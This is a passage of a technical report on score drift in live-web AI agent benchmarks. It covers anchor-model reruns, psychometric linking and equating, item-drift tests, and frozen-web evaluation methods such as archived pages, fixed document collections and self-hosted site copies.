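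The choice of subset must not depend on the anchor's own first results. An anchor fails some tasks through bad luck and will pass a few of them next time even if the web stays the same, so a subset of its failures would show false upward drift.

### What reruns have found

No published study appears to have rerun an unchanged agent on live-web research tasks after many months. One reason, according to *TimeWarp*, is that repeating experiments over such long periods is essentially impractical. The longest gap in published reruns of live-web agents appears to be the 30 days in *EverydayBench*.

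Fresh runs of three agents showed no systematic decline over that gap, while stored answers scored 7.6 points lower when Huang and colleagues graded them again. Grader inconsistency cannot explain a fall that large, because grading one set of answers five times in quick succession gave averages between 85.5% and 86.3%. The stored answers had gone out of date, but the agents could still find current ones.

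The fresh runs are the better evidence about drift, and they suggest it was small over that month. But they cannot rule out a gradual change, because a drift of one point could easily go unnoticed with 77 tasks and three agents. One point a month would add up to 12 points in a year.

Research on search engines covers longer periods. LongEval is a shared competition in which teams run the same search systems on successive collections of web pages. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy et al., 2025) describes monthly collections from the French search engine Qwant. Teams trained their systems on data up to February 2023, and the organizers tested them on collections from March to August. The organizers also ran the keyword method BM25 on every collection as a common reference, or pivot system, which serves the same purpose as an anchor model.

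The table shows scores for BM25 and three teams' systems. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant pages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. The leads over BM25 are calculated from these scores.

| System | March | May | August | Lead in March | Lead in May | Lead in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 | – | – | – |
| SARD (mixed analyzer) | 0.367 | 0.374 | 0.307 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.053 |
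| RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 | 0.205 | 0.191 | 0.127 |
| RACOON (run 1) | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 | 0.264 | 0.159 | 0.114 |

Almost every system in the competition scored lower in August than in March. The ranking changed much less, with a Kendall's tau of 0.893, which means that about 95% of pairs of systems kept their order. A system's raw score could rise while its lead over the pivot system, BM25, shrank. This happened to SARD between March and May, when its score rose slightly but BM25's rose more. Almost half of the systems improved over those two months, but only three improved relative to BM25.

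These changes combine drift with monthly changes in the users' queries and in the judgments of which pages were relevant. In *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections*, Keller, Breuer and Schaer (2024) recommend recording additions, changes and removals separately for the documents, queries and judgments. They isolate the effect of the documents by holding the queries and judgments constant. They also square each query's change in score before averaging, so that gains on some queries cannot cancel losses on others.

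Keller, Breuer and Schaer (2024), in *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation*, set out three ways to describe change over time. If S and P are the first scores of a system and the pivot, and S′ and P′ are their later scores, the measures are

- the relative change in the system's own score, (S − S′)/S
- the change in its relative lead, (S − P)/P − (S′ − P′)/P′
- the effect ratio, (S′ − P′)/(S − P), which is 1 if the lead stays the same.

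On one measure, the system monoT5 scored 0.337 in both June and September 2022, but BM25 rose from 0.314 to 0.324, so monoT5's lead shrank and its effect ratio was only 0.55. The ratio becomes unreliable when the first lead is close to zero. For example, another system, E5, led BM25 by about 0.001 on a different measure in June and by 0.013 in September, which gave a ratio of 17.4. For agents, reporting the lead at each date in points is clearer.

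Predicting drift from changes in the documents would take less work than re-running old models. In *Towards Result Delta Prediction Based on Knowledge Deltas for Continuous IR Evaluation*, Gonzalez-Saez, El-Ebshihy and colleagues compared changes in a document collection with changes in the score of BM25, a simple keyword method. One measure of change in the text had a correlation of 0.5 with the change in score, and another only 0.12, so neither was a good substitute for a rerun, even for a method this simple.

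### Can old models show how much new ones gain?

An old model may be unable to use a new tool, so its drift can be much smaller than a newer model's. In the earlier example with two models and two webs, subtracting the old model's drift removed only half of the web's contribution to the new model's score.

LongEval shows that the same problem can occur when scores fall. Between March and August, BM25 lost 10% of its score, RISE lost 22% and RACOON lost 33%. Anyone who used BM25 alone to estimate how much harder the searches had become would have badly underestimated the stronger systems' losses. The results on search in *ScholarCatalyst* suggest that drift can also be larger for weak models. A newer model may therefore drift more or less than the anchor.

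Re-running anchors of different abilities shows how much drift varies with ability on a particular test. Suppose three anchors that first scored 25%, 45% and 60% drift by +2, +5 and +8 points. Stronger models seem to gain more from the new web, so a model that scores 75% may have gained more than 8 points. This pattern is still uncertain. If each drift estimate has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the 6-point difference between the weakest and strongest anchors has a standard error of 2.8 points. Extrapolating to a model stronger than any of the anchors adds more uncertainty, especially if that model can use a kind of tool that none of them can.

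Evaluators can keep the anchors up to date by storing each new model's first run and testing the model again a year later. The best model of 2027 then becomes an anchor for 2028, and its drift over that year shows how much a strong recent model gains from new material. Older anchors should stay in the set as long as they score well above zero, because they connect the new results to the earlier ones.

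## Putting scores from different dates on one scale

Re-running an old model shows how far its score has moved, but not what a new model would have scored on last year's web. To estimate that, an evaluator needs a rule for converting scores from one date to another. Exam boards need such a rule whenever they write a new version of an exam, because versions differ in difficulty. Linking is any method of relating scores from two tests. Equating is the strict form of linking, which makes scores from the two tests interchangeable.

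### What equating requires

A common way to link two tests is to match the averages and spreads of their scores. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives the formula. A score x on the new test becomes

y = M′ + (S′/S)(x − M)

on the old one, where M and S are the average and standard deviation of a group's scores on the new test, and M′ and S′ are the group's average and standard deviation on the old test. Suppose a class averages 60 on the new test with a standard deviation of 10, and 50 on the old test with a standard deviation of 12. A new score of 70 then converts to 50 + 1.2 × 10 = 62.

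Anyone can apply this formula to any two tests, even unrelated ones, so the calculation alone does not make the scores interchangeable. Moses lists six requirements for interchangeable scores, which Paul Holland and Neil Dorans compiled from earlier work. The table applies them to one live-web test that agents take on two dates.

| Requirement | Difficulty on the live web |
|---|---|
| Both tests measure the same abilities | A leaked answer turns a research task into a search for that answer |
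| Takers work under the same conditions | The web is one of the conditions, and it has changed |
| Both sets of scores are highly and equally reliable | Agents' scores vary between runs, and unreliable websites can add to the variation at one date |
| Takers of any given ability have no reason to prefer either test | A model that can use a new tool does better on the later web |
| The conversion is the same for every group of takers | Weaker and stronger models may drift by different amounts |
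| Converting a score and then converting it back gives the original score | None, if the evaluator uses a suitable formula |

Moses describes these requirements as goals that real exams rarely meet in full. A live-web test by definition fails the second requirement, and it often fails the fifth. Converting its scores between dates is therefore linking rather than equating, and the converted scores are estimates that depend on which models supplied the data.

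*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) proposes two measures of how much a score conversion differs between groups of test takers. An evaluator with only a few anchor models can make a simpler check by calculating the conversion from each anchor separately. If these conversions differ by more than chance would explain, no single conversion suits every model.

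### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US students to follow trends in their learning. In 1986, the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to have fallen sharply since 1984, while those of 13-year-olds had risen slightly. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. NAEP had also changed parts of the assessment between the two years. Beaton and colleagues could not rule out these changes as the cause, and they could not estimate the effect from the existing data.

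NAEP therefore gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to a sample of students in 1988, according to Education Week (1988). Statisticians call this method a bridge. Running an old and a new model on both an old and a new version of the web applies the same idea to agents.

*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) explained that the large fall probably appeared because the 1986 assessment had put the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick and colleagues advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They still did not fully understand the 1986 results, and NAEP again left them out of its published trend.

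A live-web evaluation has the same weakness, because its tasks can stay the same while the web changes. Zwick and colleagues also recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-term trends only after including them in two consecutive assessments. An evaluator of agents could run a task on two dates before relying on it to link scores.

### Linking through anchor models

One way to link two tests is to have the same takers complete both. Moses warns that with people this works only if tiredness, learning and the order of the tests do not affect the scores. A student who sees the same questions a year later may remember them or have learned more in the meantime. A frozen model starts the second test in the same state as the first if the scaffold deletes its notes and files after each run. Evaluators can therefore repeat the same tasks with the same takers, which exam boards can seldom do.

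This example adds a stronger anchor to the earlier one, which had two models and two webs. All the scores are invented. The numbers in brackets are log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a proportion. Log-odds are useful here because adding to or subtracting from them never produces a score below 0% or above 100%.

| | Old web | New web | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker anchor | 30% (−0.847) | 36% (−0.575) | +0.272 |
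| Stronger anchor | 40% (−0.405) | 49% (−0.040) | +0.365 |
| New model | 45% (−0.201) | 57% (0.282) | +0.483 |

Suppose the evaluator does not know the new model's score on the old web and has only the weaker anchor. Subtracting the anchor's shift of 0.272 from the new model's 0.282 leaves 0.010, which converts back to a score of 50.2%.

With both anchors, the evaluator can draw a line from new log-odds to old log-odds. Its slope is

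(−0.405 + 0.847) / (−0.040 + 0.575) ≈ 0.83.

The new model is 0.322 above the stronger anchor on the new web, so its estimated lead on the old web is 0.83 × 0.322 ≈ 0.266. Adding this to the anchor's old-web value gives −0.405 + 0.266 ≈ −0.140, which converts to a score of 46.5%. With only two anchors, matching averages and standard deviations gives the same line.

| Method | Estimated score on the old web |
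|---|---|
| Subtract the weaker anchor's 6 points | 51.0% |
| Subtract the weaker anchor's log-odds shift | 50.2% |
| Subtract the stronger anchor's log-odds shift | 47.9% |
| Draw a line through both anchors | 46.5% |
| Run the new model on the old web | 45.0% |

The methods disagree because stronger models gained more from the new web. A single shift applies the same gain to every model. The line allows the gain to grow with ability and predicts a gain of 0.42 for the new model. The real gain was 0.48, and the difference of 0.06 accounts for the last 1.5 points.

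The line is closer in this example, but it is more sensitive to chance. If each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the line's result would have a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 4 for the single shift. If the stronger anchor had happened to score 47% on the new web instead of 49%, the line would have given 49.6% instead of 46.5%.

These errors grow when the new model scores far above the anchors. For a model that scored 85% on the new web, the line gives 74% on the old web and the single shift gives 81%. The anchors scored only 36% and 49%, so their scores are not enough to tell which estimate is right. Changing the stronger anchor's score to 47% would raise the line's estimate to 80%.

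*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a similar problem with a reusable set of test questions. The set includes only questions that at least one reference model answers correctly 20–80% of the time, but these give a poor estimate of a model's ability if that model is stronger or weaker than all the reference models. The paper proposes generating new questions near that model's limit. These would not measure how much a strong model gains from a better web, which requires a strong anchor or a direct run on a copy of the old web.

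A third anchor would test whether the relationship is a straight line, since a line fits any two points. Ideally, this anchor would score above the new model, but often no available model does. In that case, an evaluator can report a range, such as 46–50% in this example, and state that the new model scored higher than every anchor.

Linking each year to the one before also lets random errors build up along the chain, as Moses notes, citing the standard textbook by Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan. If each yearly link has an independent error of 2 points, five links together have an error of about 4.5 points. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT, a US college admissions test, linked each new version to four old ones, which made a faulty link easier to spot. Evaluators who keep their oldest anchors can do the same by linking new results directly to the first year.

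### Linking through anchor tasks

If no old model survives, an evaluator can link two dates through tasks that different models took at both. The difficulty of these anchor tasks has to be the same on both dates. The two-parameter item response formula from the previous section shows how the method works. In log-odds, it becomes

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b),

with ability θ, task difficulty b and sharpness a as before.

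The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1 to every θ and every b does not change its result. Software usually sets zero at the average ability of the models in the data. If stronger models take the test a year later, zero shifts to their higher average, and every task appears easier.

Mean-sigma linking uses the anchor tasks to undo this. If b₁ and b₂ are the tasks' difficulties in the first and second years' data, then

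A = SD(b₁)/SD(b₂) and B = mean(b₁) − A × mean(b₂),

where SD is the standard deviation. An ability θ₂ from the second year converts to θ₁ = Aθ₂ + B. Difficulties convert in the same way, and each a is divided by A.

The table shows five invented anchor tasks. In the last column, someone has published a tool that makes task 5 easier.

| Task | First year | Second year, no drift | Second year, task 5 easier |
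|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Without drift, A is 1.2 and B is 0.6, so a new model's ability of 1.0 on the second scale converts to 1.8 on the first. With the easier task 5, A becomes 1.66 and B becomes 1.16, and the same ability converts to 2.8. If a is 1, the model's predicted chance of passing task 5 in its original, harder form rises from 65% to 84%. This increase comes from the effect of the tool, not from any improvement in the model.

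Five tasks make the arithmetic easy to follow but are too few in practice. Moses repeats a long-standing rule that anchor questions should number at least 20 or make up at least 20% of the test. They should also resemble the rest of the test in content and average difficulty.

### Testing for item parameter drift

Item parameter drift is a change over time in a task's difficulty, relative to the other tasks, for takers of equal ability. To test for it, the evaluator calculates A and B without the suspect task, then compares the task's first difficulty with its converted second one:

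z = [b₁ − (Ab₂ + B)] / √(s₁² + A²s₂²),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two difficulties. This version ignores the uncertainty in A and B, which is small only when there are many anchor tasks.

Without task 5, the other four tasks give A = 1.2 and B = 0.6. Task 5's second difficulty then converts to 1.2 × (−0.5) + 0.6 = 0.0, compared with the original 1.2. If both standard errors are 0.3, z is 1.2/0.47 ≈ 2.6, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time. A high z doesn't prove drift, because about one in 20 stable tasks will exceed the usual cutoff of 1.96 by chance, so the evaluator should read the transcripts for task 5. If they show that an outside change made the task easier, the evaluator should remove it from the anchors and recalculate the link.

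The test also cannot detect a change that affects all the tasks equally. Suppose improvements to the web lowered the difficulty of all five tasks by 0.5. Every gap would be zero, because no task had moved relative to the others, but B would be 0.5 too high and every new model would appear 0.5 more able than it is. As with release-day scores, the data would not show whether the models were better or the tasks were easier. Rerunning one old model would reveal the difference. Its ability has not changed, so if the link shows it rising by 0.5, the tasks must have become easier.

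### Live-web tasks and sealed tasks

Live-web tasks make poor anchors because a faster training package or a better search index may help with most of them at once, and the drift test will not detect a change they all share. A sealed task is safer because it comes with all its files and runs without an internet connection, so new pages and dead links cannot affect it. Its owner also has to keep it private, since a newer model may have been trained on a published task. Privacy is hard to guarantee with a hosted model because the provider receives the text of every task.

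The disadvantage of sealed tasks is that they do not resemble the live-web tasks whose scores they have to link. They can show that a new model writes better code, but not that it searches better or judges sources more reliably. In the invented example, the new model is 0.65 log-odds better than the weaker anchor on the old web. Suppose its lead on sealed tasks is 0.9 because its coding has improved more than its searching. Adding 0.9 to that anchor's old score would predict 51% for the new model on the old web, where it actually scores 45%. If its searching had improved more than its coding and its lead on sealed tasks were only 0.4, the prediction would be 39%.

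To see whether the two kinds of task measure similar skills, an evaluator can run several models on both at the first date. Moses reports a guideline that scores on two different tests should have a correlation of at least 0.866 for the tests to be linked. At that level, knowing a model's score on one test halves the uncertainty about its score on the other, because 1 − √(1 − 0.866²) = 0.5. But models from many different years can produce a high correlation because later models tend to be better at everything. Models released at about the same time give a stricter check, though a handful of them will give only a rough estimate of the correlation.

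### Linking two versions of METR's test

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures their ability with a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a revised set of tasks and called this version Time Horizon 1.1.

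Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, linked seven of these models across the two versions in August. He plotted the logarithm of each model's new time horizon against the logarithm of its old one and fitted a line with a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). The slope would have been 1 if the revision had multiplied every time horizon by the same number. At 1.206, a tenfold difference between two models on the old version becomes about a 16-fold difference on the new one, with a range of about 10 to 25. Anyone who combined old and new results without converting them could mistake part of this stretching for faster or slower progress.

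This link measures the effect of changes to METR's tasks and testing infrastructure, not the effect of the web, but it is relevant to score drift because it shows how little seven common models can establish. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa calculated that, with seven models, the slope would need to differ from 1 by about 25% for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models, if they were as spread out and as noisy as these seven.

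Costa's method also falls short of equating because it uses ordinary regression, which treats the old time horizons as exact. Regressing the old results on the new ones would give a somewhat different line. He recommends choosing common models from across the range of scores and from different families, and rerunning a fixed panel of open-weight models. None of the 35 open-weight models in his sample had a METR time horizon, so the existing link depends entirely on closed models.

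A second comparison shows that the choice of scale also matters. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with their scores on the harder MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 in log-odds, 1.312 in raw percentages and 1.984 in logarithms of the scores, so the same results look like a simple shift in log-odds but a large stretch in logarithms. Detecting a 10% difference in slope on the log-odds scale would require about 23 models scored on both exams. Because MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options, Costa presents the comparison as a test of the method, not as a way to equate the two exams.

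### Scales that join many benchmarks

Models that have never taken the same test can still share a scale if enough other results connect them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to data from the research group Epoch AI. They fitted the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. To fix the scale, they set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning. They also left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models provide few connections.

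On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The formula explains an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Its main simplification is to describe each model with a single number, which doesn't capture strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

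Ho and colleagues give each benchmark a single difficulty for all dates. Their formula depends only on capability minus difficulty (C − D), so if changes to the web make a benchmark 0.2 easier, a model tested afterward looks 0.2 more capable on it. Drift would affect only part of their data, because many of the benchmarks do not involve the web. The external scores also contain error because different evaluators often used different scaffolds. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet scored well.

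*xbench* directly addresses the problem of a changing web. It proposes collecting results for each version of an agent at each date and using the two-parameter formula to fill in the many gaps left when old versions go offline. The method recovered a plausible rise in ability on OpenCompass, a leaderboard that changes its questions every one to three months, but that test did not involve a changing web. The paper also describes the effect of the parameter *a* backwards, since a higher value makes the curve steeper, not gentler.

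To apply this method to drift, an evaluator has to treat the same task at two dates as two separate items. Otherwise the formula will use a single difficulty for both dates. At least one unchanged agent then has to take the tasks at both dates, or the two halves of the table will have no agent or item in common.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) uses a table with even more gaps, containing only 10.3% of the possible scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Lin and Lin fit a separate curve to each benchmark and give less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. To test the weighting, they added copies of existing benchmarks, which provide no new information. Models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking with the weighting and 1.95 without it. The weighting did not noticeably improve predictions of results on other benchmarks, and it could backfire when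 models had reported scores on different benchmarks. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating the weights separately for each model.

Near-duplicate anchor tasks can distort a drift estimate in the same way. If ten anchor tasks all involve fine-tuning a model on public data, one new dataset may make all ten easier. Comparing task descriptions would help an evaluator identify such a group, but it would miss tasks on different subjects that rely on the same website. The evaluator can find those by comparing the web addresses that agents visited.

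### When there are too few models

Item response theory needs many test takers. *A Comparison of IRT Observed Score Kernel Equating and Several Equating Methods* gives 500 as the usual minimum and treats that as a small sample. Some studies of language models reach this minimum. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used between 3,467 and 4,680 models for each of five benchmarks, and every model answered every question. Agent evaluations are far more expensive. Ndzomga estimated a cost of $800 per agent for a group of standard benchmarks, and at that rate testing 500 agents would cost $400,000.

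Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied what happens with fewer models. They simulated results under 18,000 sets of conditions, using realistic task difficulties and model abilities from six benchmarks. Because they had set the true values, they could check whether four common estimation methods recovered them. The traditional methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and task difficulties when there were few models or abilities did not follow a bell curve.

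Both conditions are common in agent evaluations. A typical set might contain three strong models from one company and two weak ones from another, so the abilities form clusters. Related models may also share training data and fail the same tasks, so five versions of one model provide less information than five independent models. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for tasks that are unusually easy or hard for one family compared with other models of similar ability. It represents each family by its model with median accuracy, so the comparison does not depend on the family's best model. Evaluators can apply the same idea to drift. If a task became easier only for one company's anchors, that company's search tool may be the cause.

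More detailed results can partly make up for testing few models. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) uses which wrong option each model chose, because statistical models that use only right-or-wrong results become unstable with few test takers. Most agent tasks have no answer options, but repeated runs can provide pass rates. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fits item response models to probabilities as well as to single right-or-wrong results. Knowing that an anchor passed a task in four of five runs gives more information about the task's difficulty than a single pass does.

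Repeats cannot replace a range of abilities, however. Suppose four anchors each attempt 200 tasks once. The two-parameter formula then requires estimating 400 task values and four abilities from 800 results. Running every task five times would produce 4,000 results, but each task's curve would still be fitted to only four levels of ability. With so few anchors, the straight line in log-odds is a better choice because it has only two values to estimate, and the evaluator can plot all four anchors to see whether they lie close to it.

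## Giving agents a frozen copy of the web

Linking estimates what a new model would have scored on an older web. An evaluator who kept a copy of the older web can run the new model on it and measure the score directly. Evaluators use five main methods to freeze the web, which cover different parts of it.

| Method | What stays fixed | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of scraped pages | The text of pages gathered for each task | Broad research questions |
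| Document collection with its own search engine | The pages and the order of search results | Comparing agents, or search engines, over several years |
| Self-hosted copy of a site | The pages and layout, and sometimes the site's working parts | Tasks in which agents click, type or place orders |
| Replay of stored tool responses | The reply to each recorded request | Data services that receive predictable requests |
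| Date-limited search | Only the latest date of the results | Searches for papers and other dated documents |

### An archive of scraped pages

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes RetroSearch, an archive built at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-assisted research. The paper's test has 89 tasks of eight types, such as finding a number, tracing a claim to its original source and compiling a dataset. About 40% come from work for clients. Another 25% ask the agent to reproduce a published analysis without opening the page that contains it.

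To fill the archive, a program searches for background on each task, uses the results to write more specific searches, and repeats the process. If the task is to list notable cybersecurity incidents, it searches for ransomware attacks, data breaches and annual security reports, then expands each topic. It stores every page it can download. The median number of pages per task ranges from 9,993 for judging a claim to 110,946 for gathering evidence. Bosse and colleagues avoided using an agent to choose the pages because the archive might then favor agents that search in the same way.

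When an agent sends a search during the test, RetroSearch does the following:

1. It sends the search to Google on the live web.
2. It looks for a stored copy of each result in its own archive and in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.
3. It removes any result that has no stored copy.
4. It has a language model write a new preview of each remaining page.
5. It returns the list in Google's usual format.

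RetroSearch freezes the pages but still ranks them using Google's current results. Bosse and colleagues assume that this has little effect and plan to study it. The effect could grow with time, because as new pages fill Google's results, RetroSearch will have to remove more of them and will return shorter lists. It will also omit any stored page that Google no longer lists. An evaluator can prevent both problems by running a separate search engine over the archive.

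Bosse and colleagues ran 11 models twice per task on both the live web and the archive, within two months. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Live web | Archive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
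| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Nine of the 11 models scored lower on the archive, and the average fell by 0.03. The web had little time to change, so missing pages are a more likely cause than drift. The ranking changed less than the scores. Of the 55 pairs of models, 49 kept their order, five reversed it and one became a tie. The tie was at the top, between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which o3 had led by 0.06 on the live web. With only 89 tasks and two runs, chance could explain a change of this size.

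Pages missing from the archive can make a task harder or easier. If the archive lacks the page with the answer, every agent is likely to fail. If it lacks pages with wrong or outdated answers, agents have fewer chances to make a mistake. Bosse and colleagues consider the second problem harder to prevent, because they can predict the route to the right answer more easily than the many routes to wrong ones.

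An archive also can't be used to test every product. Bosse and colleagues could not connect RetroSearch to commercial research tools such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which come with their own search. They had to test these tools on the live web, using only the 66 tasks that did not require blocking a page.

### A document collection with its own search engine

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) froze the search engine as well as the pages. They gave OpenAI's o3 each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. It failed on 124 questions, and for another 137 the researchers could not download all the pages. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions, finding better evidence where they could, and approved 830.

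To add pages that could distract an agent, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and included the pages that Google returned for these. The finished collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 supporting and 76.3 distracting documents per question. Its questions may be easier than BrowseComp as a whole, because the evidence for many of the 436 excluded questions was hard to find or download.

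The table shows the percentage of questions eight models answered correctly with no search, with BM25 keyword search, and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which searches by meaning.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 36.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
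| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 |

Replacing the BM25 search engine with a better one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, more than doubled the scores of both Claude models and changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 by 3.5 points with BM25 but trailed it by 7.5 points with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Two evaluators using the same stored pages but different search engines could therefore disagree about which model is better.

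In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google search. This falls between its two scores on the frozen collection, so a test on the same stored pages can be harder or easier than one on the live web, depending on the search engine. The high score with Qwen3-Embedding-8B is unsurprising because the collection is small and contains the evidence for every question.

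To check whether the collection was too small, Chen and colleagues added general web pages until it had 9.77 million documents, almost 100 times as many. They then retested two weaker agents. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the search engine but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25, probably because BM25 estimates word rarity more accurately when it has more documents. Qwen3-Embedding-8B's lead over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7.

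Chen and colleagues conclude that the small collection is enough to rank agents and search engines. The better search engine stayed ahead for both agents. But the agents swapped ranks when they used BM25, although only a few questions separated them each time. Neither agent scored above 11%, so the test is weak evidence of how a much larger collection would affect GPT-5.

A fixed collection with labeled evidence can also show why an agent fails. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to search with the better engine. Most of its errors therefore came from not finding or not reading the evidence, partly because the search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. Adding a tool that opened whole documents raised the score to 43.6%.

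*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) indexes two large general collections instead of gathering pages for particular questions. One is ClueWeb22-B, which has about 87 million English pages from the most visited part of the web in 2022. The other is a FineWeb crawl from December 2024, with more than 180 million documents. Researchers can search both through a free service that keeps the same pages and rankings over time.

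A second tool returns the stored text of any page in the collection. A grader that checks citations can use it to read the same version the agent saw, which avoids the problem *EverydayBench* has with pages that change.

Ning and colleagues tested five systems on 1,000 complex questions from Bing's search logs. They ran each system once with its usual commercial search service and once with ClueWeb22-B. The scores are the percentage of key points from relevant documents that a language model judged to be in the system's report.

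| System | Commercial search | Frozen collection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 | 42.8 |
| Search-o1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| Search-R1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Four of the five systems did better on the frozen collection, ClueWeb22, and the average rose by 3.3 points. The grading probably explains some of this, because the key points came from ClueWeb22 pages that Bing users had clicked, and systems that searched ClueWeb22 were more likely to find those pages.

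The ranking changed only where two systems had nearly tied. Results on individual questions were less consistent, especially on whether the cited pages supported a report's claims. A frozen collection may therefore give a reliable ranking without showing which questions an agent would answer well on the live web.

### Self-hosted copies of sites

Agents that click links, fill in forms and use menus need a copy that looks and behaves like the original site. Sun, Shi and Chen (2025) made such a copy of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, for the 510 tasks in WebArxiv. The tasks include finding papers that meet several conditions and comparing the experiments in different papers.

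A program followed links and saved each page's code, a screenshot, an outline of its parts, and the files that control its appearance and behavior. During a test, a browser with no internet connection displays the stored pages. Every run uses the same browser version and screen size, because a change in either could move a button. This method works well for arXiv because its server sends nearly complete pages. A site that builds its pages inside the visitor's browser, such as an interactive map, is harder to copy.

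Sun and colleagues also chose questions whose answers should not change. Of 1,000 candidate tasks, they removed 167 that had expired, including 62 of the 200 about finding papers. This keeps the answer key valid but leaves out questions about recent work, which researchers often ask. The best model, GPT-o1, completed 47.6% of the remaining tasks.

If a task requires the agent to change something on a site, evaluators need more than stored pages, so they run a working imitation of the site with its own database. WebShop is an imitation store with more than a million Amazon products, and WebArena includes shopping, social media and productivity sites. *TimeWarp* uses the same approach to give one site several designs. An agent can place an order or post a message without affecting anyone, and the evaluator can restore the database before the next run. But the agent can't leave these few sites,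 so they are a poor substitute for the web in open-ended research.

### Replaying stored responses

An evaluator can also record every request an agent sends to a tool and the reply. When a later agent sends the same request, it gets the stored reply. *DynamicMCPBench* uses this method to score agents without depending on live services.

Replay works best when agents are likely to send identical requests, such as for one company's annual report from a given year. It works less well for searches, because two agents rarely choose the same words. If a task takes ten requests and each independently has a 90% chance of matching a stored one, all ten will match only about 35% of the time.

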